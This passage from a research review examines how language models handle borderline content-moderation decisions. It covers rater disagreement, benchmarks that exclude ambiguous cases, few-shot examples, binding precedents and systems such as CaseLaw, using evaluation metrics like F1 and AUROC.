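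PVI also helped to predict whether Llama 70B would match an individual moderator's action in a disputed case. For a typical removal, the estimates imply about a 47% chance of a match when the comment's PVI was one standard deviation below average and 59% when it was one standard deviation above. The moderator's experience had a smaller effect. The forum mattered about as much as the text, with the chance of a match ranging from 46% to 60% across typical forums.

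These results suggest that models make more errors when a comment's text gives little indication of the final decision, whether or not people disagreed about the comment. Disputed comments are often of this kind, but disagreement alone does not make the decision unpredictable.

### Would a better model do better?

The researchers call disputed cases intrinsically difficult and suggest that more capable models may not be enough. PVI cannot establish this, because it measures difficulty for a particular family of models. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such a family can usually use less information than the text contains, and that presenting the same information differently can make more of it usable. A stronger model might therefore predict a decision even when RoBERTa's PVI for it is low. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* adds that a negative PVI can result from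 a wrong label.

The scores of the six models are ambiguous too. Llama 70B beat Llama 8B by 0.12 on disputes among humans but by only 0.01 on undisputed human decisions. Size may help most on hard cases, or the larger model may just have favoured one answer less, without judging the comments any better. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33 on an even mix, so the smaller model's 0.39 suggests that it heavily favoured one answer. No model scored above 0.52 on these disputes, but all six were small or mid-sized, and much stronger models have appeared since.

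Lu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving people and models the same information to see whether the people did better. They used 2,166 pairs of images and text, judged under rules based on the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. In 1,248 of the pairs, a missing fact could change the outcome, so the researchers supplied an audience, such as children, and a purpose, such as medical education. Two trained experts, tested on a sample, then reached a macro-F1 of 91.5 out of 100 on the outcome. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 67.1. The context was enough for the experts, so a better model should be able to use it too.

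General ability does not seem to guarantee such progress, however. Lu and colleagues also had models and experts judge whether each case contained enough information for a decision. The best model was Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, with a macro-F1 of 64.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.6, GPT-5.4 51.7 and Gemini 3.1 38.6, while the experts scored 88.9. When the researchers also gave the models the policy broken down into separate conditions, most scores rose by 5.5 points at most, and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.8. The experts may have scored higher partly because they were trained to apply the categories.

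A stronger model might recognise a troll that a weaker one misses, but it cannot reconstruct a conversation that its prompt leaves out. If two moderators disagree and each would defend their own decision, the model can at best predict which of them will act last.

### When raters split

Foo and Khoo report high agreement between crowd workers and language models, but their figure leaves out the hard cases. They studied forum comments in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. Ninety-five workers labelled 11,997 comments, with three workers on each, and all three agreed on whether a comment was safe only 52.9% of the time. The researchers also had labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. When the three workers were unanimous and the three models were too, people and models gave the same label 94.1% of the time.

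Only 3,332 comments, or 28% of the total, met both conditions. The models agreed with the workers' majority on 94.1% of these, but they were comments that both models and people find easy. If the models matched the majority on only half of the rest, their overall agreement would be about 62%. Foo and Khoo leave the ambiguous comments to future work.

Ruiz and colleagues scored models on harder questions. Their annotators answered five questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all connected with the 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 on whether a post was political and 0.74 on whether it concerned Saxony. It was 0.48 on whether the post was intolerant, and 0.55 and 0.38 on two questions about entertainment. The researchers put the first two questions in an "agreement" set and the other three in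 a "disagreement" set. Because they sorted questions rather than posts, the intolerance question counts as hard even for a clearly hateful video.

On the agreement set, the models' F1 scores against the annotators' majority ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 for political content and from 0.40 to 0.84 for Saxony. High human agreement therefore did not always make a question easy for models.

For the disagreement set, the Brier score measured how closely a model's answers matched the split among annotators. Each model answered every question five times. If three of five annotators called a post intolerant and the model did so in all five runs, the squared error was (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. The Brier score is the average of these errors, so lower is better.

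On intolerance, the question closest to ordinary moderation, mid-sized models did best. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.17 and the 27B version 0.31, where lower is better. Qwen 2.5 VL 7B scored 0.12 and the 72B version 0.20. A model that answered "50%" for every post could never score worse than 0.25, so the largest Gemma would have done better by doing that. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them too confident, so they give the same answer every time even when people are divided.

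The largest Qwen model did best in its family on both entertainment questions, so size was not always a disadvantage. Subtracting one set's scores from the other's does not show how far agreement fell, because the two sets use different metrics. F1 measures how well a model picks the majority's answer, while the Brier score also measures how well it reflects the minority's.

### Content written near the policy line

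Zhao and colleagues used the same measure for easy and hard texts, so their figures do show a drop in agreement on the hard ones. The texts are requests to AI systems and the systems' responses, in 13 languages, so they are only a rough substitute for users' posts. The rules come from AI laws and guidelines. Five language models labeled the texts, and crowd workers then judged whether a sample of them broke the rules. For each type of text, ten workers judged each of 260 examples.

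| Type of text | Individual answers matching the models' label |
|---|---|
| Simple requests | 88.1% |
| Requests in a plausible professional setting | 82.8% |
| Requests with wording added to fool a safety model | 82.8% |
| Responses written near the policy line | 72.6% |
| Average | 81.6% |

Taking the majority of the ten answers raised agreement with the labels on the responses to 82.7%. If every response had been equally hard and the workers had erred independently, the majority would have matched the label about 89% of the time. The vote was tied or went against the label on 45 of the 260 responses, and random mistakes are unlikely to explain all of these cases. Either most workers misread the rule in the same way, or the models had chosen the wrong label.

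Agreement between models and these labels fell even further. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which received the relevant rule with each text, had an F1 of 0.85 on simple requests and 0.61 on responses. Its recall fell from 94% to 44%. It flagged almost none of the permitted responses, so it mostly erred by missing subtle violations. Zhao and colleagues trained their 7B model on other requests from the benchmark but not on responses, and its F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.66. Responses and requests differ in more than how borderline they are, so the drop may have other causes too.

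### When parts of a policy give different answers

A post can be borderline because it fails one part of a policy and passes another. Zhang and colleagues separated three tests that moderation rules often combine: whether the language is offensive, whether the writer intends harm, and whether the text gives practical help to someone who wants to cause harm. They asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to apply one test at a time.

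The datasets had no separate labels for these tests, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features and then applied cut-offs. A text counted as practical help, for example, if it scored above 3 for a harmful theme and above 4 for either step-by-step instructions or vivid detail.

On a set of messages to chatbots, the models matched the original labels, which combine several kinds of harm, 90–94% of the time. But when the tests for intent and practical help called for different answers, the models got both right in only 6–17% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a dataset that OpenAI built to test moderation, they got both right in 24–53% of such cases.

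Llama 70B made a typical error on the message about killing a person and getting away with it. It correctly flagged the message for intent, but also flagged it for practical help, which the message doesn't contain. A platform that bans instructions but tolerates angry or morbid questions would remove too much if it relied on this model.

The labels derived from GPT-4.1's scores and the chosen cut-offs are not definitive. When five annotators checked 200 of the texts, any two of them agreed 71% of the time on intent and 83% on practical help. Individual annotators matched the derived labels 80% of the time on intent and 92% on practical help. If errors on the two tests were independent, a person would match both labels about 74% of the time, well above any of the models. The sample overrepresented cases where the two tests conflict but also included others, so the human figure may be somewhat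 too high.

### The cases that benchmarks throw away

Researchers often remove the hardest cases before they test a model. Zhao and colleagues kept a text only if at least four of their five labelling models agreed on it, so even the 72.6% agreement on near-line responses excludes the texts that most divided the models. Foo and Khoo trained their main classifier only on the 72.2% of comments on which their three labelling models agreed. They also collected 200 comments they considered especially difficult, but they compared prompts using only the comments in this set on which the models agreed with each other.

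For *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu and colleagues first excluded rules that depend on a user's history or a platform's private information, so the benchmark does not cover some kinds of missing context. Experts then reviewed the 1,161 cases on which the models' labels conflicted and removed 86 of them, about 7%, because they could not find a stable interpretation based on the evidence. Reasons for removal included a policy with incompatible readings, a conflict between the image and the text, and a decision that would require guessing the poster's intent.

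There is a good argument for removing such cases. If the experts cannot defend a label, a model that disagrees with it may be right, and counting the disagreement as an error would make the test worse. Lu and colleagues also kept many cases with missing context by making "not enough information" a correct answer, but they had no similar answer for cases where the policy itself was ambiguous.

The resulting scores cover only cases that experts could settle. The removed cases are too few to change the overall figure much, but without them the benchmark does not measure how models handle the most ambiguous content. Moderators on a live platform cannot skip those cases, because they must either leave each post up or take it down.

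## What an example can tell a model that the policy text does not

A moderator who cannot settle a post from the policy alone can look up how colleagues decided similar ones. A platform can give a model the same help by adding policy examples to its prompt. If the model then agrees with moderators more often, it may have learned from the examples which posts moderators consider violations. But the examples may only have corrected the format of its answers or made it flag more posts, and neither would help much on borderline cases.

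### How platforms choose examples

Policy experts can write examples or select them by hand. Majumdar and colleagues tried three automatic methods on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. For random examples, they drew ten posts for each type of violation. For typical examples, software turned every post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places posts with similar meanings close together. It averaged the embeddings of all posts with the same label and picked the ten posts closest to that average. For retrieved examples, it picked the ten posts under each label that were closest to the post under review, so the examples changed with every post.

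Paired examples are two similar posts that receive opposite decisions because of one difference. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard includes such a pair in a sample policy on dangerous viral challenges, such as overdosing on the medicine Benadryl. The policy forbids "Where can I buy Benadryl to try the challenge?" but allows "Where can I buy Benadryl?" The pair shows that the decision depends on the stated purpose rather than the mention of the drug.

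| Kind of example | Changes with each post? | Best at showing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | No | Points the experts had in mind | Misses problems nobody foresaw |
| Random | No | The range of past decisions | Few examples near the line |
| Typical | No | What an ordinary violation looks like | Hardly any examples near the line |
| Retrieved | Yes | How moderators decided similar posts | May be similar only in topic |
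| Paired | Usually not | The difference that changes a decision | Someone must find or write a pair for each distinction |

Examples taken from past decisions also include past mistakes. The researchers disagreed with about one in six of the Bluesky moderation decisions they checked, so a similar share of the violation examples may have the wrong label.

### Precedents that bind

Most prompts only show examples, and the model can still decide the new post differently. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, propose a stricter method based on how courts use precedent:

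1. Software retrieves the past cases most similar to the new one, 15 in their main tests.
2. A person or a model decides whether each past case applies. A case with a critical difference does not apply, even if the right outcome happens to be the same.
3. The decisions in the cases that do apply determine the new decision.

When a model does the second step, it sees one past case per prompt and decides only whether that case is a precedent for the new one, without giving its own verdict on the new post. In tests with people, binding precedents did significantly better than written rules in four of five groups, while precedents that were shown but not binding did so in one.

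*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu that also automates the judgment of relevance. Each of the 16 precedents nearest to a new post gets one vote if it is similar enough, and the post receives the label with the most votes. The similarity threshold varies by precedent and is stricter where a violation is only implied. If no precedent qualifies, a person reviews the post. The platform can apply a new policy by relabelling old cases, without changing the model or the prompt.

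Binding precedents make decisions easier to audit because anyone can look up the cases behind them. But if a precedent was decided wrongly, the system will repeat the mistake, whereas a model that only sees the precedent as an example could still decide correctly.

### What a model can pick up from examples

Suppose the forum that bans "insulting other users" adds some comments to its prompt, each with the decision made on it. Most simply, the model can learn the answer format from these examples. If every example ends in "0" or "1", the model is more likely to answer that way than to write a paragraph. This can raise measured agreement, since a program may count an answer it can't parse as wrong even if the judgment is right.

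Examples also give the model an impression of how often to flag comments. If three of the five example comments are violations, as in Thomas and colleagues' few-shot prompts, the model may treat violations as common.

Examples can also clarify a vague term such as "insult". If the forum shows the model "Only an idiot would believe that" with the decision "allowed", the model has evidence that a comment must have a target to count as an insult.

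Finally, examples can convey a distinction that the policy never states. The forum's moderators might remove "your code is garbage" when someone says it to a newcomer but leave it up between regulars who tease each other. Chen and Zhang note that communities often leave such norms unwritten. To learn this norm, a model would need several examples that differ in who is speaking to whom, and the same information about the new comment.

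A single example fits many rules. If a forum shows "Only an idiot would believe that" with the decision "allowed", a model could infer that "idiot" is too mild to matter, or that users may insult each other's beliefs. A paired example rules out some of these readings. If the forum also shows "Only an idiot like you would believe that" with the decision "removed", the word "idiot" cannot explain the difference, because both comments contain it.

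OpenAI's guide, written with ROOST, an organisation that develops open-source safety tools, recommends including examples of both violations and permitted posts. For a long policy with several categories, it suggests shortening each category to 300–600 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), including one or two examples of each kind. The guide gives no scores for prompts with and without examples to support this advice. Examples are a sensible way to convey a distinction, but a handful cannot cover every distinction in a detailed policy.

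### Recognising a familiar task or learning a new rule

Researchers call a model's use of examples in its prompt in-context learning. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, divide it into two abilities. In task recognition, the examples help the model identify a task it already knows from training. In task learning, the model works out a new rule from the way the examples pair texts with labels. If a model only recognises the task, it makes no difference which example had which label:

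p(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = p(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ})

Here *x* is the new text, *y* is its label, and *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the example texts and their labels.

Pan and colleagues separated the two abilities by changing the labels on examples from 16 datasets, some of them about toxic language. With random labels, only task recognition could help. The models still beat chance, but accuracy improved little with larger models or more examples. In another test, the researchers removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so the models had to learn from the examples what each number meant. Small models did poorly, but accuracy rose with model size and with more examples, and the largest GPT-3 model did as well with 16 number-labeled examples as with ordinary labels.

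A model given several hateful comments labelled "violates" may identify the task as hate speech detection and apply the general idea of hate speech it learned in training, which often works on clear cases. Borderline cases require information about what this platform counts as a violation, which the examples provide by pairing posts with decisions. A platform can check whether a model uses this information by shuffling the labels among the examples. If agreement with moderators hardly falls, the model was probably relying on what it learned in training.

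Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, ran similar tests on a moderation task, detecting texts that advertise drugs, gambling and other illicit goods or services. They swapped the labels "illicit" and "benign" in the examples given to a small Mistral model. With fewer than 16 examples the model did badly, but with 32 or more it did about as well as with the correct labels. When they removed the labels from 32 examples, the model did worse than with no examples. It wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless texts, compared with 8% when the examples had labels.

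Four to six examples may therefore be too few to teach a small model a rule that contradicts its training, though larger models may need fewer. Even when a model seems to have learned a new rule, Pan and colleagues concede that it may have matched the examples to a concept from its training, which would be a more advanced form of task recognition. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the distinction between recognizing a task and learning one by tracing the two abilities to different attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier words it uses.

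### The order and mix of examples

Two prompts with the same examples in a different order can produce different decisions. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, across several tasks and models. Accuracy varied by about 2.0 percentage points (one standard deviation) when the order changed, and by about 2.3 when the examples changed. For GPT-5 nano, the order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. An order that worked well on one set of maths problems did no better than average on another.

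The order of the examples can affect a model's labels, partly because of recency bias, a tendency to give the label that appears last among the examples. When Wu and colleagues put all the illicit examples at the end of the prompt, the model wrongly flagged many more harmless texts. With the harmless examples at the end, it made fewer such errors but risked missing violations. The effect of order shrank as they added examples. The standard deviation of F1 across shuffles was about 0.05 with eight examples and less than 0.01 with 64.

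Models can also favour the label that most of the examples have, which researchers call majority-label bias. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias varies widely between models and tasks. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) finds that, on a reading task, the label of even a single example changed the results of some models but not others.

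Because of these biases, a platform has to choose between showing the model enough violations and giving it a realistic idea of how rare they are, even if it mixes the order of its examples. Majumdar and colleagues used ten examples for each of nine types of violation but only ten permitted posts, so 90% of the set were violations. Among random Bluesky posts, the true share was 2.7%. A set of 100 examples that matched that share would contain only two or three violations, too few to cover nine types.

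### Flagging more posts is different from judging them better

Many models can score how likely each post is to be a violation and flag the posts that reach some threshold. Examples can raise all the scores without changing the order of the posts. In the invented scores below, the model flags posts that score at least 0.5, shown in bold.

| Post | Moderator's decision | Score without examples | Score with examples |
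|---|---|---|---|
| A | Violation | **0.92** | **0.98** |
| B | Violation | **0.81** | **0.94** |
| C | Permitted | **0.66** | **0.88** |
| D | Violation | 0.47 | **0.79** |
| E | Permitted | 0.41 | **0.73** |
| F | Permitted | 0.36 | **0.66** |
| G | Violation | 0.30 | **0.58** |
| H | Permitted | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| I | Permitted | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| J | Permitted | 0.05 | 0.14 |

With examples, the model catches all four violations instead of two, but it also flags three permitted posts instead of one. The ranking from A to J is the same, so the platform could have made the same decisions without examples by lowering the threshold to 0.25.

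The AUROC statistic measures the ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violation has a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted post, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Four violations and six permitted posts make 24 pairs. The violation scores higher in 20 of them both times, so the AUROC is 0.83 in each case. The last column below shows what would happen if other examples moved post G up to third place and the model still flagged only three posts.

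| | Without examples | Same ranking, more flags | Better ranking, same number of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Precision | 67% | 57% | 100% |
| Recall | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Percent agreement | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| F1 for violations | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

F1 and kappa both rise in the middle column, although the model is no better at telling violations from permitted posts. F1 can rise even when the model gets worse at ranking posts. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports one test in which retrieved examples slightly raised a model's F1 while its AUROC fell almost to 0.5.

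Flagging more can still be useful if a model has been missing too many violations. But changing a threshold takes less compute than adding examples to every prompt, and it doesn't require a library of past cases. To test whether examples improve judgment, researchers can compare AUROC with and without them. If a model gives only labels, they can at least report its flagging rate under each prompt. A rise in recall with no loss of precision would be stronger evidence of improved judgment than a rise in F1.

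### Why the nearest cases can mislead

Retrieved examples seem most promising for borderline cases, because they show how moderators decided the most similar posts. But moderators are likely to have removed some of the posts that resemble a borderline one and allowed others. Suppose they removed 95% of the posts that resemble a clear violation. If software picks five of these at random, all five will have the same label about 77% of the time, and the majority will almost always be "removed". If moderators removed 55% of the posts that resemble a borderline one, five random picks will all agree only 7% of the time. The majority will be "removed" in 59% of draws and "allowed" in 41%, so the outcome depends heavily on which posts the software picks.

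Retrieving fewer cases does not solve the problem. Chen and Zhang found that a small set of retrieved cases sometimes included none with the right decision, so no choice among them would have been correct. Retrieving more cases makes it more likely that one has the right decision, but the additional cases are less similar to the new one.

Software can also find cases that are similar in the wrong way. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a review that begins "I despise this show for its lack of originality". The example closest in wording, "I adore this show despite its lack of originality", has the opposite label. In moderation, a news report that quotes a slur may resemble an attack that uses it, and the two questions about Benadryl share most of their words. Mazzoni and Failla point out that, for legal theorists, the difficult part of following precedent is deciding which features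 make two cases relevantly similar. An embedding measures overall similarity without using the policy that determines which features count.

This may help explain why the models in the Bluesky study flagged too many posts, especially as "rude", when Majumdar and colleagues gave them retrieved examples. The software had to find ten posts for every type of violation, even when the new post was harmless. A mild remark about an election could come with ten election posts that moderators had removed as rude. The permitted examples all came from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies, so an ordinary user's remark might have sounded more like the removed posts than the permitted ones.

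Lu, Li and colleagues accept that broad similarity misses distinctions between borderline posts. Their system therefore extracts each post's main claim, topic, type of expression and six to eight suspicious phrases before comparing posts. This should help it match posts on features that matter to the policy, if the extraction keeps them. The researchers also advise platforms to balance the labels in the case library and avoid near-duplicates, because many copies of one wrongly decided case could outweigh better precedents.

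A very similar case with the opposite decision can still be the most useful example, but only if the model compares it with the new post instead of copying its label. Models can copy labels. Wu and colleagues hid an exact copy of the new text, with its correct label, among up to 127 unrelated examples, and three of the four models they tested still gave the right answer almost every time. That test does not show whether a model would reject a precedent that differs in one crucial word.

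Disagreement among the nearest cases can also suggest that a post is borderline. The Xiaohongshu system treats a nine-to-seven vote the same as a unanimous one, but a platform could instead send posts with close votes to a moderator.

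## Experiments that add examples or precedents

Adding examples to a prompt that contains a written policy has had effects ranging from a loss of about four percentage points to a gain of 22. Replacing the written policy with past cases has produced gains of up to 37 points over the policy. Google's tests, which most closely resemble the ordinary work of trained moderators, fall near the bottom of this range. With the larger of Google's two models, the best kind of example raised agreement by about three points on two policies, one point on a third and not at all on the fourth.

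### The same few examples in every prompt

Thomas and colleagues first hand-picked five comments per policy as examples. These were meant to represent the whole policy, so the hate speech examples attacked different protected groups. In a later test, software picked five new examples for each comment. The table gives the percentage of 20,000 comments on which each model agreed with Google's moderators.

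| Policy | Model | Policy only | Hand-picked examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Larger | 90.1 | 90.3 | 91.1 |
| Hate speech | Smaller | 89.8 | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| Violent extremism | Larger | 88.1 | 89.3 | 91.1 |
| Violent extremism | Smaller | 80.7 | 85.6 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | Larger | 87.2 | 86.2 | 90.1 |
| Harassment | Smaller | 83.7 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Election misinformation | Larger | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.2 |
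| Election misinformation | Smaller | 96.1 | 97.5 | 92.5 |

Hand-picked examples changed the larger model's agreement by −1.0 to +1.2 points. The smaller model's agreement rose five points on violent extremism. With examples, it caught 82% of the violations in that category, up from 68%, but it also wrongly flagged more of the permitted comments.

Learning the answer format can't explain these gains, because even the prompt without examples opened with a dummy policy, a question and an answer, which showed the model how to reply. The hand-picked examples also made the prompts up to 61% longer, a large increase for a change of about a point.

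Models can perform worse with a few examples than with a single sentence of policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset. The table shows the average F1 over five categories, including hate and self-harm.

| What the prompt contained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definition | 0.752 | 0.810 |
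| Three violations and three permitted texts | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| Policy drafted by OpenAI's general research agent | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Policy drafted by the researchers' own program | 0.792 | 0.831 |

The researchers' program starts from the one-sentence definition. A larger Llama model searches the web, turns what it finds into rules, merges the duplicates and sorts the rules into sections. Some of the rules are odd, such as one, based on a newspaper article about sex offenders, that sexual messages often contain fewer first-person pronouns. The drafted policies still produced the best average scores.

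The six examples hurt performance most in the vaguer categories. Qwen's F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.551 on harassment but only from 0.939 to 0.927 on sexual content. Six texts can hardly represent everything that counts as harassment, and a small model may give them too much weight. However, the researchers picked the examples at random, so a platform can't infer much from this result about examples its experts chose carefully.

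### New examples for each comment

For each comment, Google's software retrieved the three most similar violations and the two most similar permitted comments from the rest of the test set. Compared with the policy alone, these examples raised the larger model's agreement from 87.2% to 90.1% on harassment and from 88.1% to 91.1% on violent extremism. Each gain is roughly 600 more matching decisions out of 20,000.

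The examples seem to have improved the model's judgment on these two policies. On harassment, its recall rose from 93.7% to 96.4% and its specificity from 80.7% to 83.9%. On extremism, both figures rose by about three points. The model flagged almost exactly the same share of comments as before, about 56% for harassment and 49% for extremism, so a change in its flagging rate can't explain the gains.

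The smaller model, by contrast, flagged more comments under all four policies with retrieved examples than with the policy alone. This helped on extremism, where it had been flagging too few. On election misinformation, its specificity fell from 96% to 85% and its agreement with the moderators by 3.6 points. Three of the five examples were always violations, and the smaller model may have favoured the more common label.

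Google's set-up suited retrieval because the software could search thousands of comments from the same period, judged by the same workforce. A platform facing a new kind of abuse would have few close matches to show the model, at least until moderators had decided some cases.

Lu, Li and colleagues found a much larger gain at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. Twenty expert moderators rated 50,000 posts on a four-level scale, from safe to high risk, for how much they stirred up hostility between men and women. On 5,000 test posts, a Qwen model with only the written policy had an average recall of 49.8% across the four levels, where random guessing would score 25%. With retrieved examples, it reached 64.9%. The researchers call the retrieval baseline "fixed few-shot" because its library of cases stays the same when the policy changes, though the software still retrieves examples from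 it.

### What a wrong or outdated label costs

Thomas and colleagues also tested the effect of a labelling mistake by reversing the verdict on one of the five retrieved comments, chosen at random. The largest losses they report, both on election misinformation, were 4.6 points for the larger model and 7.2 for the smaller one. They conclude that the smaller model is more sensitive to errors.

Those losses are relative to the hand-picked examples, so they combine the effect of the wrong label with the effect of switching to retrieved examples. The smaller model had already lost five points from the switch. A comparison with correctly labelled retrieved examples isolates the mistake, and on these three policies it reverses the conclusion:

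| Policy | Larger model, all labels correct | Larger model, one label reversed | Smaller model, all labels correct | Smaller model, one label reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91.1 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Harassment | 90.1 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Election misinformation | 98.2 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 90.3 |

One wrong label lowered the larger model's score by 2.2 to 4.2 points and the smaller model's by 0.7 to 2.2. This fits the finding of Pan and colleagues that larger models learn more from how examples pair texts with labels. A model that relies more on the labels improves more when they are correct, but also does worse when they are wrong. With one label reversed, the larger model did worse on all three policies than with no examples.

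Real libraries already contain such mistakes. The Google researchers disputed 8% of the labels on permitted comments and about 2% of those on most kinds of violation. If they were right and the errors are independent, a prompt with two permitted comments and three violations has about a 20% chance (1 − 0.92² × 0.98³) of containing at least one wrong label. Wrong labels have therefore probably lowered the published results for retrieved examples somewhat, and a cleaner library might produce higher scores.

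A policy change can make thousands of existing labels wrong. At Xiaohongshu, Lu, Li and colleagues added exemptions to the policy, such as one for factual posts about one person that don't generalise to everyone of that gender. The exemptions changed the correct label for 20% of the posts. The average recall of a model that still saw examples with their old labels fell from 64.9% to 53.8%. The new policy was also somewhat harder to apply, since the model without examples fell from 49.8% to 46.1%. Outdated examples were still better than none, but their advantage shrank by about half, from 15.1 percentage points to 7.7.

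### Keeping the possible answers fixed

Precedents can raise a score by narrowing the options. Suppose a forum has 12 rules and the retrieved cases involve only two of them. A model choosing among those two rules and "no rules broken" has a much easier task than one choosing among all 12, even if it learns nothing else from the cases.

Mazzoni and Failla controlled for this by giving models the full list of rules both with and without precedents, which were the five most similar past cases. They tested Jev and Laya, two "System One Models", which read ordinary text as a language model does but return a choice or a probability directly instead of writing an answer. A decision counted as correct only if the model named the right rule or correctly answered that no rule was broken.

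| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit forums, 12,742 comments | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Reddit forums of all sizes, 5,658 comments | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech rules, 3,302 sentences | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev gained 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points, with all 95% confidence intervals well above zero. The gain in the six large forums doesn't depend on searching the test data for precedents. When Mazzoni and Failla repeated that test with precedents from a separate training set and a fuller version of the prompt, Jev gained 11.4 points on one set of comments and 12.9 on another.

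Even with precedents, Jev scored only just above 50% across forums of all sizes. A program that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%, because half of the Reddit comments broke no rule. Without precedents, Jev scored slightly less than that.

Much of the improvement also came from naming the right rule. On the simpler question of whether a comment broke any rule, Jev's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 71.1% in the six large forums and from 71.2% to 76.6% on Facebook's hate speech rules. A platform that only has to decide whether to remove a post should therefore expect a gain closer to 5.4 points than to 22.2. The larger gain matters more to a platform that has to tell users which of 41 rules they broke.

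Laya used the precedents much less well. On Facebook's rules, it flagged nearly everything with or without them, and its accuracy on the yes-or-no question rose only from 59.3% to 59.6%. In tests on offensive language with no written policy, precedents raised Jev's AUROC on two datasets, by 0.027 and 0.005, and lowered Laya's by 0.097 and 0.089. Both models improved on a set of Bluesky posts, but about a quarter of the original set was selected because it resembled moderated posts, which made close precedents unusually easy for the software to find.

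In another test on the Facebook data, Mazzoni and Failla removed the written policy and replaced the names of the rules in the precedents with arbitrary codes. Jev answered the yes-or-no question slightly more accurately with the codes (83.3%) than with the real names (78.2%). Jev could only have learned what the codes meant from the precedents. By contrast, the small Mistral model that Wu, Guo and Mi tested on illicit advertising did better with meaningful labels such as "porn" and "gambling" than with abstract ones.

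### Letting past cases decide

In all these tests the model could disregard its examples. Chen and Zhang made precedents binding, and gained up to 33 points over written rules. In their method, Case Law Grounding, GPT-4 Turbo judged which of 15 retrieved cases were relevant, and the new comment received the most common decision among those. If there was a tie, or if GPT-4 Turbo found none relevant, the comment received the same decision as the closest case.

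For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo received the written rules in a single prompt and decided for itself. Chen and Zhang ran the same comparison with people, and also asked them for their own verdicts after they had looked through the past cases. Those verdicts show how people decide when they see precedents but don't have to follow them. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to written rules, in percentage points.

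| Group | GPT-4 Turbo, binding | People, binding | People, cases only shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +32.9 | +16.0 | Not significant |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.9 | +23.3 | Not significant |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +10.6, not significant | +3.3, not significant | +20.0 |
| Toxicity, raters who had seen abuse | +23.6 | +16.7 | Not significant |
| Toxicity, raters who had also been targets | +20.8 | +19.1 | Not significant |

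In four groups, people did better with precedents than with written rules, but only when the precedents were binding. In r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where users ask others to judge their conflicts, the opposite happened. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which may leave less for precedents to clarify. They did not test non-binding precedents with GPT-4 Turbo because they had no workable way to fit all the cases into one prompt. The human results therefore can't show that precedents must be binding for a model, and the gains at Google and in the Jev tests came from non-binding examples.

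The samples were tiny. People judged 30 comments from r/AmItheAsshole, 20 from r/Games and 10 from r/Coronavirus. For r/Coronavirus, a gain of 23.3 points amounts to two or three comments. Each test also compared five groups, which raises the risk of a false positive. A common correction would require a *p*-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05. Three of GPT-4 Turbo's gains meet that threshold, and the one for r/Coronavirus narrowly misses it, at 0.011. In samples this small, the lack of a significant result for the cases that people only saw is weak evidence that showing them has no effect.

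The two methods also differed in more than their source of guidance. GPT-4 Turbo made one judgment from the rules but 15 from the cases, and a vote over many judgments can be steadier than a single answer. It also had the outcome of each past case when it judged whether that case was relevant. If it would have removed a new comment on its own, it could mark the cases that ended in removal as relevant and the others as irrelevant, so its own judgment of the comment would influence a procedure meant to exclude that judgment.

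Xiaohongshu's CaseLaw goes further and takes the final vote without a language model. Lu, Li and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, including Meta's Class-RAG. For Class-RAG, Meta fine-tuned a Llama model to judge a text alongside four retrieved examples, the two nearest safe ones and the two nearest unsafe ones, each with an explanation (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The figures below are average recall over the four risk levels.

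| Method | Original policy | After the policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Retrieved examples, old labels kept | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Model trained on past decisions | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% |
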